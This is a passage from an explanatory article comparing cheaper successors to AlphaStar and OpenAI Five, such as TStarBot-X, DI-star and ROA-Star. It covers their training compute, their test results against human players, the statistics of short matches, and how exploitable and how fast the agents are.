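| Updated version | Master | 57 | 11–0 |
| Updated version | Master | 57 | 13–0 |
| Updated version | Grandmaster | 57 | 7–0 |
| Updated version | Grandmaster | 57 | 4–1 |

The results in the first version are weaker than they look because both Masters were playing Zerg, which wasn't their usual race. One usually played Protoss, and the other played Protoss and Terran. The agent's only loss was to Lurkers. It responded with Overseers but used them badly, and the team also listed scouting among the agent's weak points.

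In the updated tests, TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games, including 11 of 12 against the two Grandmasters. An agent with a two-in-three chance of winning each game would win at least 11 of 12 about one time in 19, so TStarBot-X was very probably better than these two players in this match-up. But Grandmasters are not necessarily professionals, and Han and colleagues identify the human players only by league. They say they could not give the agent an official rank because they had no access to Battle.net.

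TStarBot-X won without issuing far more commands. It averaged 232 actions per minute and peaked at 609, while AlphaStar's Zerg agent averaged 259 and peaked at 1,192. As with AlphaStar, though, each of its actions did more than a human's, because both agents select units and give the order in one step, while a person has to do these separately. About 84% of TStarBot-X's actions had an effect, compared with only about 50% for an early version that had to select units separately.

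For the matches in the first version, the agent played on just a laptop with one GeForce GTX 1650, a budget graphics card, which added an average delay of 134 milliseconds.

### The dispute with SCC's team

The Tencent and inspir.ai teams criticised each other's work, partly based on versions that the other team had already replaced or would soon replace.

Wang and colleagues object that TStarBot-X relies on hand-made rules and that its human opponents were only at Master level. The final version of their paper, dated 9 June 2021, keeps both objections, but the second applies only to the first TStarBot-X paper. The updated TStarBot-X paper includes results against Grandmaster players. SCC's human tests are still stronger because the final SCC agent also beat two professionals.

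The objection to the rules still holds, because the updated TStarBot-X also uses them. A few rules are worthwhile for someone who wants a strong StarCraft agent on a small budget, but they are a drawback for anyone who wants to know how small a budget a general method needs to learn the game. SCC and AlphaStar also depended on human knowledge, through recorded games and the statistic z, and SCC's team chose which strategies some exploiters should practise. TStarBot-X went further than both by writing the right move into the training.

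In the updated paper, Han and colleagues complain that nobody had thoroughly assessed SCC's changes to AlphaStar, and that SCC's implementation and many of its experimental settings were unclear. They were criticising an early version of the SCC paper, which was first released on 24 December 2020. The final version compares several network designs and amounts of imitation data, which answers part of the complaint, but the criticism of its league training still applies.

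Tencent's team published its code and trained parameters, so outsiders could check its claims or continue its training.

Huang and colleagues later wrote that SCC performs comparably to professionals but, unlike Wang and colleagues, judged it far faster than humans. They also wrote that neither SCC nor TStarBot-X reached professional level while both keeping to a limit on actions and using less computing than AlphaStar. They made these judgements when introducing their own system, and two of them, Xipeng Wu and Hongsheng Yu, had also worked on TStarBot-X.

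## What have open projects achieved, from DI-star to a single machine?

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, released the code and trained parameters of its StarCraft II agent DI-star, as Tencent had done with TStarBot-X. It also released a reduced training procedure for anyone with one good PC, though DI-star's full training took 128 GPUs. Agents trained on a single machine have beaten the game's built-in bots, which are much weaker than professionals.

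### What SenseTime released

SenseTime opened the DI-star repository in July 2021 as part of OpenDILab, its open-source platform for decision-making AI. According to a copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the developers added the training code by the end of January 2022 and the one-PC version that April. They also released a program that turns recorded games into z files, which summarize human strategies, an idea AlphaStar introduced.

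Anyone can download the trained agents and play against them. The developers rate the imitation-trained agent at Diamond level and the main reinforcement-learning agent at Master or Grandmaster. Four other agents have particular styles. For example, Abathur tends to build Mutalisks, and Zagara tends to attack with an early Roach rush.

All of these agents play only Zerg against Zerg. They also work best on old versions of the game. The team trained them on versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.3 and tested them on 4.10.0. Patch 5.0.9, released in March 2022, affected their play so much that the developers stayed on 4.10.0. Retraining after each patch, as OpenAI did, is expensive for a project that has already finished its main run.

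The stronger agents promised in the README were still on the to-do list in the copy from late 2024. Good First Issue's *opendilab/DI-star* dates the repository's last change to March 2025.

### How DI-star trained

Like AlphaStar, DI-star was trained first by imitation learning and then in a league. The project's manual, *guidance to small scale training*, lists the settings and hardware.

Imitation training used 160,000 recorded games by players rated above 4,000, then 7,000 games by players rated above 5,800. The first stage took two days on 56 Nvidia A100 GPUs and 1,792 CPU cores, and produced an agent that won 87% of 100 games against the elite bot. The second stage raised this to 97%. If an update took one second in both stages, imitation training used about 130 GPU-days.

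The league had four learning agents, as AlphaStar's had for each race. Three were the usual main agent, main exploiter and league exploiter. The fourth, an "expert exploiter", practised one group of hand-picked strategies at a time, such as Mutalisk or Hydralisk play.

Late in training, exploiters that restarted from the imitation agent could hardly catch up with the league. The team instead restarted them from an old copy of the main agent, an idea it credits to TStarBot-X. SCC's agent branching also helps with this problem.

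Several other changes dealt with problems that AlphaStar's design causes for Zerg players:

- AlphaStar can select at most 64 units at a time, but a Zerg player may have more than a hundred. DI-star can select all of them.
- A z can tie an agent to a plan that has already failed. DI-star's developers recorded how long each human game lasted and switched off its z once the agent's own game had run longer. This helped the agent to move on after an early rush failed.
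- They left reactive buildings, such as anti-air defences, out of the strategy summary, so that the agent would build them when it needed them and not just because a human had.

DI-star's team saved memory by giving the value function only selected facts about the opponent rather than the opponent's full view of the game. This let them fit six sequences of play on each GPU instead of four. TStarBot-X's team had made a similar cut. DI-star's developers don't measure the effect of each change separately, so their results are better evidence that the changes worked together than that any one of them helped.

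### DI-star's computing and its human opponents

The league trained on 128 A100s, 32 per agent, while about 10,000 CPU cores ran the games. Each agent's learner made 2.2 million updates at about 1.5 seconds each, which comes to 38 days, but the developers also report two months of training. Pauses or slower stretches could explain the difference. The run therefore used between 4,900 and 7,700 GPU-days, compared with TStarBot-X's 8,200 on older V100s.

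An update used 192 sequences of 64 steps, or 12,288 steps. Over the whole run, the four learners processed

4 × 2,200,000 × 12,288 ≈ 1.1 × 10^11 steps,

about 10% more than TStarBot-X's learners. Each DI-star learner processed about a seventh as many steps as an AlphaStar learner did.

In June 2022, SenseTime (2022) announced that DI-star had reached parity with top professional players after five weeks of training and 100 million games. Five weeks is close to the 38 days that the manual's settings imply. If a game lasts ten minutes on average, 100 million games are about 1,900 years of play, compared with roughly 4,400 years for the four AlphaStar agents trained on a single race.

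Ten minutes is probably too long for the average game, however. At AlphaStar's average of 370 milliseconds per step, each player takes about 1,600 steps in a ten-minute game, so 100 million games would produce more steps than DI-star's learners processed. If the learners used every step once, from one player in each game, the average game lasted less than seven minutes and the games totalled about 1,300 years of play. Short games would fit the developers' finding that agents tend towards simple rushes in Zerg against Zerg.

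The evidence that DI-star matches professionals is weak. SenseTime gave no scores and named no opponents. It relied mainly on the testimony of Zhou Hang, an eight-time Chinese StarCraft II champion who by then headed technical research in the company's game division. The README mentions games against Harstem, a Dutch professional, but gives no result. Harstem normally plays Protoss, so if he played Zerg against DI-star, he was also not playing his best race.

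DI-star's developers rate the released agent Master or Grandmaster, which is more modest than SenseTime's announcement. On its page about DI-star's computing platform, SenseTime also acknowledged that AI's performance varied a lot from race to race and that AI did not yet understand the game better than people. DI-star's hardware is well documented, but the evidence that it plays at a professional level comes mostly from SenseTime.

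### ROA-Star and sixty games against professionals

Tencent published much better human tests in 2023. ROA-Star, Huang and colleagues' improved version of AlphaStar's league, learned Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction.

ROA-Star's main change was to give most exploiters a particular strategy z to practise. Each time an exploiter restarted, the system chose one of three roles for it:

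| Role | Chance | Starts from | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 30% | The current main agent | One that the main agent wins with most often |
| Explorative | 50% | The imitation agent | One that the main agent carries out badly |
| As in AlphaStar | 20% | The imitation agent | None |

Each exploiter kept the same z until its next restart, while the main agent received a new one for each game. Exploitative exploiters could therefore train only on fine control of one strong strategy. Explorative exploiters looked for strategies that the main agent had neglected.

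The second change was to teach the agents to work out what the opponent was doing. Huang and colleagues trained a separate network on human games to predict the opponent's hidden units, research and building locations from what the player had seen. During league training, the agents received this network's summary of the opponent as an extra input.

The agents also earned a reward for scouting. Let H(t) be the error of the prediction at time t, measured as cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the truth a low probability. The reward was

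max(H(t) − H(t_min), 0),

where t_min is the moment in the next 30 seconds when the error is lowest. Sending a unit to look at the enemy base reduces the error and so earns a reward. There was no penalty when the error rose, because the opponent's position naturally gets harder to predict as a game goes on.

Huang and colleagues tested these changes separately and together in five-day runs on the same hardware. They measured each version's main agent by its win rate against its toughest opponent among the main agents from all the runs. The copy of AlphaStar won 6% of those games. Adding the opponent predictions and scouting reward raised this to 19%, and adding the new exploiters instead raised it to 21%. ROA-Star, which has both, won 50%, so no other main agent beat it more than half the time.

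The opponent predictions helped most against an attack with Stalkers, a ranged Protoss unit. With the predictions, the agent won 52% of games against that attack, compared with 22% without them. Against three other strategies, the predictions raised its win rate by 6 to 10 percentage points.

These comparisons are the best evidence from StarCraft II projects after AlphaStar that a better league makes a stronger agent, because they used the same hardware and measured wins. They don't show how much computing the changes save, because Huang and colleagues stopped training the AlphaStar copy before it caught up.

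Each of ROA-Star's four agents used 64 V100s and 4,600 CPU cores for 50 days. The total, 12,800 GPU-days, is more than TStarBot-X or DI-star used.

Huang and colleagues write that they used "orders of magnitude less resources than AlphaStar", but their own figures don't support this. AlphaStar's main agent trained on 1.9 × 10^11 steps, about four times as many as ROA-Star's 4.4 × 10^10. Training four AlphaStar agents, enough for one race, took about 45,000 TPU core-days, 3.5 times the number of GPU-days ROA-Star used. A GPU and a TPU core differ in speed, but probably not by enough to bring the difference in compute to a factor of 100. ROA-Star also used somewhat more CPU time than those four AlphaStar agents.

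Huang and colleagues tested ROA-Star against three Chinese professionals, who each played 20 games in two sessions a week apart. All three normally played Protoss. They could watch replays during breaks and were encouraged to look for weaknesses in ROA-Star. Two of them chose to be paid more for winning. A fourth professional, herO, played two best-of-three matches. ROA-Star had to wait at least 130 milliseconds between actions and averaged fewer than 240 actions per minute.

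| Opponent | World ranking among Protoss players | Score (ROA-Star first) |
|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3–2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10–10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12–8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10–10 |

ROA-Star won 35 of these 65 games, so it played at a professional level in this match-up on this map. Huang and colleagues also call it superhuman, which is hard to reconcile with a 54% win rate.

ROA-Star won an initial best-of-five against each of the three Chinese players, then did worse as they learned how it played. Against Jieshi and MacSed, it won at least three of the first five games but finished 10–10 with each, so it won at most seven of the last 15. Testing it in only one match against each professional, as SCC was tested, would have made it look stronger.

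### Against the built-in bots

Teams with one machine have mostly tried to beat StarCraft II's built-in bots, which come in ten levels. Level 7 is the elite bot, and levels 8 to 10 cheat.

In August 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, released an interface for training agents. They reported in *StarCraft II* (2017) that standard reinforcement learning could not learn to beat even the easiest bot, level 1, in the full game.

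A year later, Tencent's TStarBots beat the bots at all ten levels, in Zerg against Zerg on one map. One of the two agents used reinforcement learning, but it chose among large actions that the developers had written by hand, such as constructing a certain building or attacking a certain area, and ordinary code worked out the individual clicks. The other agent followed only hand-written rules. Chiu noted in *StarCraft II’s best bots crushed by Tencent’s AI algorithms* that human players could still beat Tencent's AI.

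Large actions save computing because the agent makes fewer decisions per game. A network that has to place every click must discover by trial and error that a long series of clicks produces a barracks. If one action builds the barracks, the network only has to learn when to build one. However, the agent can never do anything the developers left out of the list of actions.

Liu, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft II*, took their large actions from common sequences in expert games. One network chose the overall plan and others carried out parts of it. The agent trained first against the easiest bot, then against harder ones. All of this ran on one machine with 4 GPUs and 48 CPU threads. The agent won 93% of its games against level 7 and at least 94% against each of the cheating levels, but it played on a small map with a restricted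 set of units.

The same group also built mini-AlphaStar, a scaled-down copy of AlphaStar that uses the game's full set of low-level actions. Liu and colleagues found that it did worse than their own agent on the same hardware. The developers warn in the *mini AlphaStar* README that it can hardly be trained on a laptop, and they recommend a server with a GPU.

Imitation learning gets further on a single PC because it needs no new games. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes a Protoss agent trained on one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Preparing about 18,000 human games took two days, and training took about a week. A small amount of reinforcement learning then improved the agent further. It played against all three races on one map, and its opponents were again the built-in bots.

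DI-star's one-PC version needs 32 gigabytes of memory and a graphics card with 8 gigabytes. It learns from 9,000 human games in batches of 64 steps, compared with 21,504 in the full-scale imitation run. The developers suggest testing the result against the level 3 bot, a realistic but modest goal for a run this small.

Beating the bots is weak evidence that an agent would do well against good players. DI-star's imitation agent won 97% of its games against level 7, but its developers rate it at Diamond, below Master and Grandmaster. Getting from there to the top took the 128 GPUs. The bots also play predictably, so an agent that trains against them can win with a plan that a person would quickly learn to stop.

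### Language models

Since 2023, researchers have also had large language models play StarCraft II. They usually describe the game state to the model in text and turn its written answer into commands. The first such agents, including Ma and colleagues' TextStarCraft II (2023), made only high-level decisions and left scripts to carry them out, much as TStarBots had.

*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (August 2025) describes StarEvolve, an agent whose language model plans, issues low-level commands itself and checks them. StarEvolve then fine-tunes the model on its better games. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, raised its win rate against the level 6 bot from 55% to 71% and cut the amount of text it used by 37%. The fine-tuned model won 73% of its games against the level 7 bot.

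| Agent | Date | Bot level | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's first baselines | August 2017 | 1 | Could not learn to win |
| Liu and colleagues' agent | 2022 | 7 | 93% |
| | | 8, 9, 10 | 96%, 97%, 94% |
| DI-star after imitation | April 2022 | 7 | 97% |
| StarEvolve, fine-tuned | August 2025 | 6 | 71% |
| | | 7 | 73% |

The language model's results are weaker than those of agents from 2022, but it started with general knowledge instead of an architecture designed for StarCraft II. It is hard to call the agent cheap, because someone else had already paid to train Qwen, which cost far more than the fine-tuning.

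Speed is another obstacle. The research interface to StarCraft II can pause the game until the agent replies, so a slow model can beat a bot. Matches against humans don't pause this way, and top players issue several commands a second.

*SC-Phi2* (2024) describes fine-tuning Microsoft's Phi-2, a small language model, on a single GPU to predict StarCraft II games. Given a description of a player's army and economy, the model predicts the player's next four actions and who will win. It could serve as one part of an agent, but it doesn't play the game itself.

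### Cheaper ways to get experience

StarCraft II runs only on CPUs, so a league needs thousands of cores just to play its games. Two 2023 projects listed in gwern.net's *‘AlphaStar’ directory* avoid needing that many.

In AlphaStar Unplugged, Mathieu and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents entirely on recorded human games. Their best agent won 90% of its games against AlphaStar's original imitation agent, which was far below Grandmaster level.

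Rutherford and colleagues took the opposite approach in JaxMARL and made the games themselves run faster. They rewrote a set of multi-agent games to run on the same GPU as the network, and found that training was about 14 times faster than with earlier tools. One of the games, SMAX, imitates small StarCraft battles without running StarCraft II. It leaves out the economy and bases, which make long-term strategy matter in the full game. A fast simulator of the whole game would take much more work to build, and any difference from the real game could make the agent lose matches against people.

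### The League of Legends challenge

The most prominent recent plan for a match against professionals concerned League of Legends, a five-against-five MOBA with more than 160 playable characters. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the best human team in 2026, but nobody set a date. Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, reports that Musk claimed the model could play any game. Sheep Esports reported that T1, the reigning world champions, said they were ready and that a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, offered to discuss the match.

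No such match appears to have taken place by early December 2026. On 1 December, Musk's companies showed a related system, Groktimus, which played the action game Diablo IV alongside human players for three hours, as Imperatrice (2026) reported in *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer*. In October, its developers had said it was still practising League of Legends and the shooting game Counter-Strike, according to 量子位's *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (2026).

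Groktimus receives only the screen image and acts only through a mouse and keyboard, whereas AlphaStar and JueWu received data directly from the game. A small, fast network takes the last five seconds of video and outputs the next mouse movements and key presses, while a larger Grok model plans. This helps with the slowness of language-model players because the larger, slower model does not have to approve every action.

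Playing Diablo IV at its Hard setting is a far easier test than facing professionals, since the opponents are computer-controlled monsters. 量子位 reports that a few viewers suspected a human had briefly taken over from the model, and that the on-screen display of key presses could not prove where the commands came from. The developers have not published how much computing they used to train Groktimus, so even a win at League of Legends would not show that professional-level play can be reached with less computing.

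## Did the cheaper systems play as well as the originals?

The evidence of matching the originals is strongest for JueWu, which beat professional teams over ten weeks and then played well against the public. The cheaper StarCraft II systems are harder to judge because their developers mostly tested them on one map, with the same race on both sides, against a few invited players.

### How the tests differed

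In the table, "everything visible" means the agent received data at once on all units not hidden by fog, while a human sees one screen of the map at a time. A dash marks a missing figure.

| System | Heroes or races, and map | View | Average APM | Reaction delay | Human opponents and games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 17 heroes, standard map | Everything visible | At most 450 per hero | 217 ms | Professional teams, including OG (2 games); public, 7,257 games |
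| Rerun | As OpenAI Five | As OpenAI Five | As OpenAI Five | As OpenAI Five | None |
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | Protoss against Protoss, Catalyst | Everything visible, but a camera in the last game | 280 | 350 ms | 2 professionals, 11 games |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | All races, four maps | Camera | 200–259, depending on race | 110 ms, plus a wait averaging 370 ms | Battle.net players, 90 games |
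| JueWu | 40 heroes, standard map | Data from the game engine | 80.5 | 193 ms | Professional teams, 42 games; top-ranked public, 642,047 games |
| SCC | Terran against Terran, Triton | Everything visible | About 400 | 100 ms, plus a wait averaging 420 ms | 4 invited players, 20 games; 2 professionals, 4 games |
| TStarBot-X | Zerg against Zerg, Kairos Junction | – | 232 | 134 ms on a laptop | 4 invited players, 36 games |
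| DI-star | Zerg against Zerg | – | – | – | No published scores |
| ROA-Star | Protoss against Protoss, Kairos Junction | – | Under 240 | At least 130 ms between actions | 4 professionals, 65 games |

The delays in the table measure different things. OpenAI Five looks at the game at fixed intervals, and Berner and colleagues give the average time from an event to the agent's response. AlphaStar and SCC choose how long to wait before looking again, and an event can happen at any point during that wait. If AlphaStar always waited 370 ms, an unexpected event would go unnoticed for 185 ms on average, and the response would take another 110 ms, for a total of about 295 ms. The same calculation for SCC gives about 310 ms. Uneven waits make the true averages longer, but both agents can look more often during a fight.

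### What a short match can prove

A system can win every game of a short match without being much better than its opponent. The exact binomial interval shows how much room is left. If a system wins all n of its games, the lower end of the 95% interval is the win rate p for which

p^n = 0.025,

meaning that a player with that win rate would sweep the match only 2.5% of the time. For four games, p is about 0.40. SCC's four wins against professionals are therefore compatible with a system that would lose most of its games against them.

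| Result against humans | Games won | True win rates compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against OG | 2 of 2 | 16–100% |
| SCC against two professionals | 4 of 4 | 40–100% |
| OpenAI Five against professional teams, as counted by Ye and colleagues | 8 of 8 | 63–100% |
| AlphaStar, December 2018 version and camera prototype | 10 of 11 | 59–99.7% |
| TStarBot-X against two Grandmasters | 11 of 12 | 62–99.8% |
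| JueWu against professional teams | 40 of 42 | 84–99.4% |
| ROA-Star against four professionals | 35 of 65 | 41–66% |

ROA-Star has the worst record in this table, but that record is one of the best measured. SCC has a perfect score, but it might be either stronger or weaker than ROA-Star.

Ye and colleagues attribute the 10–1 record to AlphaStar's final version, but earlier versions played those games. The final version played only on Battle.net.

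The count of eight for OpenAI Five depends on which games to include. It matches the four 2–0 wins that OpenAI announced, over Team Lithium, SG Esports, Alliance and OG. Berner and colleagues list 12 games against the same teams, all wins, which would raise the lower limit to 74%. However, OpenAI Five had lost four of its five previous games against professional teams, in August 2018, and a count that starts after the last loss always gives a perfect record. Starting there is reasonable because OpenAI trained the system much further after those losses, but the agent also kept changing between October 2018 and April 2019. The version that met OG played only two games against professionals.

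These intervals also assume that every game is a separate trial with the same chance of winning. Games within a series break that assumption. A player using an unfamiliar race, as TLO was against AlphaStar, is handicapped in every game. A surprising strategy may work more than once before the player finds an answer, and the player may then start winning.

Statisticians often allow for this with an effective number of games,

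n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of games, m is the number in each series and ρ is the correlation between results in the same series. SCC's 20 test games came in four series of five. With a correlation of 0.25, they would hold as much information as 10 independent games. Nobody can estimate ρ well from so few series, so the intervals in the table are best read as the narrowest that the results allow.

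The developers also decided how much a player could learn during a series. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, points out that TLO and MaNa faced 11 different agents in their 11 games. A weakness MaNa noticed in one agent might not exist in the next, and SCC's three main agents might also have had different weaknesses. Switching agents is legitimate, since a human can also change strategy.

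### Opponents who can try again

An agent is exploitable if an opponent can find a strategy that reliably beats it, however well it does against everyone else. Average win rates are a poor measure of exploitability because most opponents never find the strategy.

OpenAI had seen the problem with an earlier bot that played one against one. Sumail, a leading professional, called that bot unbeatable, and OpenAI then let visitors to The International try to beat it by any means. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, they found three kinds of exploit in over 1,000 games. In one, a player lured the small computer-controlled soldiers away as soon as they appeared, until dozens were chasing that player around the map. Nothing like this had come up in the bot's self-play training.

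Before the public trial of OpenAI Five in April 2019, OpenAI said it didn't know whether the larger system had the same weakness. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 won a total of 42 games. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won 10 of the 42.

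One team couldn't have won ten games by luck if every team had the same 0.6% chance per game. That team was far stronger than the others or had found a strategy that worked, and probably both. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that the system didn't learn during the trial, so teams could repeat a strategy that had succeeded. The average team played only 2.3 games, which left little time to find one.

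Greg Brockman, OpenAI's technology chief, told GamesBeat that the Dota community had catalogued OpenAI Five's weaknesses but found none of the easy exploits that affect hand-written bots. The players who beat it had an average rating of 6,500, and most were in Immortal, the game's top rank, which supports his claim. A trick that any amateur could copy would have produced many more human wins. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its games, or 99.0% if abandoned games are left out.

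Professionals might have done better against OpenAI Five with more time. After losing 2–0, OG's captain N0tail said that OG would win at least one of five further games and win very reliably by the end of 50. The AI researcher Irpan quoted these remarks in a blog post just after the match and added that N0tail saw exploitable flaws in how the system handled vision, meaning which parts of the map each team could see. N0tail's prediction came from the losing side, and OG never got to test it. Something similar did happen to ROA-Star, which lost ground to three Chinese professionals as they got to know it.

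MaNa's win over AlphaStar in January 2019 raises the same question. MaNa repeatedly harassed the agent's base, which made it manage its army badly. Korzekwa considers three explanations: the agent couldn't cope with its new camera, it had trained for only half as long as the earlier agents that beat MaNa, or all the agents had flaws that a good player could find within a few games. Korzekwa favours the first two. DeepMind's own league results support the second, since agents with the longer training won 94% of games against those with the shorter training. But nobody could check whether the same harassment would have worked against the earlier agents, because MaNa never played them again.

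AlphaStar's later, anonymous test on Battle.net avoided this issue by design, because the matchmaking system chose opponents from players who had agreed to take part. Vinyals and colleagues say these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Some players identified its accounts anyway, partly because it never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts for selecting sets of units. In replays that players shared during the test, Korzekwa saw an agent that sometimes walled itself into its own base and stuck to a failing plan.

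Of the cheaper systems, only JueWu has published results from public play. Its opponents were all top-ranked players with unlimited attempts, about as strong a group as a large public test can get. They won 2.3% of their games, while people won 1.0% of finished games against OpenAI Five, but OpenAI let anyone play. Ye and colleagues give an interval of 97.66% to 97.74% for JueWu's win rate, which is too narrow because it treats hundreds of attempts by one player as if they came from hundreds of different players.

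In their published human tests, SCC and TStarBot-X played only invited opponents, and none of SCC's opponents had more than five games to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star's opponents were also invited, but three of them had 20 games each. This was the hardest published test of exploitability for any of the StarCraft II systems, including AlphaStar. Anyone can download DI-star and TStarBot-X and practise against them, but neither project has published a tally of such games.

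### Speed or strategy?

Many StarCraft players objected that AlphaStar won its first matches through precise control of its units. A player who controls each soldier perfectly can beat a larger army, and simple bots had done so for years without playing well in any other way. If AlphaStar won this way, its victories were weaker evidence of strategic skill than they seemed.

DeepMind said in January 2019 that AlphaStar was slower than its opponents. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the StarCraft site TL.net. It also took 350 ms on average to respond to what it observed.

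Averages are a poor measure here because many human actions do nothing useful. Korzekwa went through the replays in five-second windows. In AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa reached that peak early in the game by switching back and forth between workers and the main building without giving new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in a decisive battle, where every command had a purpose.

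Korzekwa then compared AlphaStar's fights with those in 15 replays of professional matches. Human peaks during combat were mostly between 200 and 350, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450 after excluding pointless or unrelated commands. AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and it reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. It also never misclicked. Korzekwa concluded that speed probably decided the matches, but acknowledges that a non-expert judged by eye what counted as combat and that the replay software could be a few seconds out.

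The whole-map view probably helped too. AlphaStar could run fights in several places without spending actions on moving a camera, and it did this very effectively against MaNa. Vinyals and colleagues later found that agents trained only by imitation won 96% of games against the elite bot without a camera and 87% with one. In a public question session after the January matches, Vinyals said the team had relaxed the agent's view mostly to save computing. A game takes about 1,000 moves without a camera and two to three times as many with one. A team on a small budget therefore has a strong reason to drop the camera, and doing so also makes the agent's task easier.

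DeepMind accepted much of the criticism and gave the October version a camera and an action limit. That version was slower than its human opponents on Battle.net by every measure Vinyals and colleagues report. With Protoss, for example, it averaged 205 actions per minute and peaked at 621, while the humans averaged 234 and peaked at 1,814.

The developers also argued that the limits made AlphaStar a better strategist. TLO, who advised the team, told Rock Paper Shotgun in *We spoke to Google about their AI* that before the restrictions the agent often favoured one type of unit and ended games with a single perfectly executed attack. Afterwards its strategies became more varied. Vinyals and colleagues also found that, in their reduced setting, agents became weaker when the action limit was either loosened or sharply tightened. They suggest faster agents spent their training perfecting fights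 instead of exploring other strategies.

TLO also judged the October version fair, describing its control as excellent but within what a human could theoretically do. TLO is a co-author of the paper, so this isn't an independent opinion. The agent still had some advantages, such as selecting any set of units in one action and reading details that people have to estimate, like the time until an enemy's next attack. But because it no longer had the whole-map view and acted more slowly, the October results are much better evidence of strategy than the 10–1 record.

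By the same standard, SCC's wins belong in the same category as those in AlphaStar's first matches. SCC played without a camera, and on average it acted twice as fast as the October AlphaStar's Terran agent. Wang and colleagues note that SCC acted more slowly than its delays allowed, probably because it had learned from human games. The professionals also praised its economy more than its unit control, which is some evidence that it didn't win by mechanics alone. But Wang and colleagues don't report its speed in combat, which was the measure that counted against AlphaStar.

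TStarBot-X and ROA-Star are much closer to the October AlphaStar in how fast they act. ROA-Star won about half its games against professionals while taking fewer than 240 actions per minute, so its results are hard to attribute to speed. It could still be more precise than a person acting at the same rate.

In a MOBA, each player controls one hero, so reaction time matters more than the number of commands. OpenAI Five responded in 217 ms on average, compared with about 250 ms for people in laboratory tests. Berner and colleagues think that people are slower than that during a real game, which would make the system's advantage larger. They acknowledge that the system also received, at every step, information that a human must click around to find, but they don't believe this biased the comparison much. Training it to read the screen would have multiplied the computing needed. Irpan watched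 the OG match and thought the play looked like that of a human with very good mechanics and no longer seemed impossible.

JueWu responded 24 ms faster on average than OpenAI Five. If fast reactions are a reason to discount OpenAI Five's wins, they are about as strong a reason to discount JueWu's. But JueWu played under harder rules, with more heroes and no banned items.

### No common scale

Rerun is the only cheaper system that played against AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, and it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. JueWu couldn't have played either one because it plays a different game.

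The systems' ratings can't be compared because they use different scales. AlphaStar's MMR came from Battle.net, which the SCC and TStarBot-X teams couldn't use. SCC's Elo scale starts at zero for its own imitation agent, JueWu's starts from a bot that never acts, and OpenAI's TrueSkill scale starts from random play. The strong StarCraft II agents all played the elite bot, but they beat it almost every time, so those results don't show which agent is stronger. Matches against the same human could have allowed a comparison, but no named professional appears in the published results of more than one StarCraft II system.

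Two systems described as reaching "the same level" have only beaten the same kind of opponent, and such labels cover a wide range of skill. OG were the reigning world champions when they lost to OpenAI Five, but Irpan notes that one ranking site had them 11th at the time. SCC beat a player who was then the best in China and mid-tier in the world, while ROA-Star narrowly beat the second-ranked Protoss player in the world. DI-star and TStarBot-X could still play each other directly, since both have public parameters and play Zerg against Zerg. They would need a map and a version of the game that both can handle, and the result would rank them only in that match-up.

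## How much did the cost fall, how fast, and how much of the fall was due to ideas?

AlphaStar used between the same amount of computing as TStarBot-X and about 160 times as much, depending on the unit and on whether the comparison covers all three of AlphaStar's races or only the one that TStarBot-X learned. Most of the saving probably came from giving agents a smaller part of the game to learn and from reusing methods that DeepMind and OpenAI had already worked out. Only Tencent's JueWu team measured how much training time a new idea saved, which was 25% in one test and at least 30% in another.

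### What each run used

The table covers one successful training run per system and excludes all earlier experiments. It also excludes imitation learning, which took a small share of the GPU time wherever a team reported it. Accelerators are the GPUs or TPU cores that did the learning and ran the policies. "Steps processed" counts a step again each time a learner reuses it. A dash marks a missing figure.

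| System | Date | Accelerator-days | CPU core-days | Steps processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | April 2019, beat OG | about 290,000 (GPU) | 14–31 million | about 10^13 |
| Rerun | July 2019, training ended | 56,320 (GPU) | 2.8 million | about 2 × 10^12 |
| AlphaStar | October 2019, *Nature* paper | 135,168 (TPU core) | 2.2 million | 2.3 × 10^12 |
| JueWu, 40 heroes | February–April 2020, professional matches | 4,480 (GPU) | 490,000 | – |
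| SCC | June 2020, professional matches | – | – | – |
| TStarBot-X | November 2020, first paper | 8,208 (GPU) | 766,000 | 9.9 × 10^10 |
| DI-star | June 2022, announcement | 4,900–7,700 (GPU) | 380,000–600,000 | 1.1 × 10^11 |
| ROA-Star | 2023, paper | 12,800 (GPU) | 920,000 | about 1.8 × 10^11 |

Most of the device counts come from multiplying processors by days:

- AlphaStar: 3,072 TPU cores × 44 days = 135,168 TPU core-days;
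- TStarBot-X: 144 GPUs × 57 days = 8,208 GPU-days;
- JueWu: 320 GPUs × 14 days = 4,480 GPU-days;
- Rerun: 1,024 GPUs × 55 days = 56,320 GPU-days.

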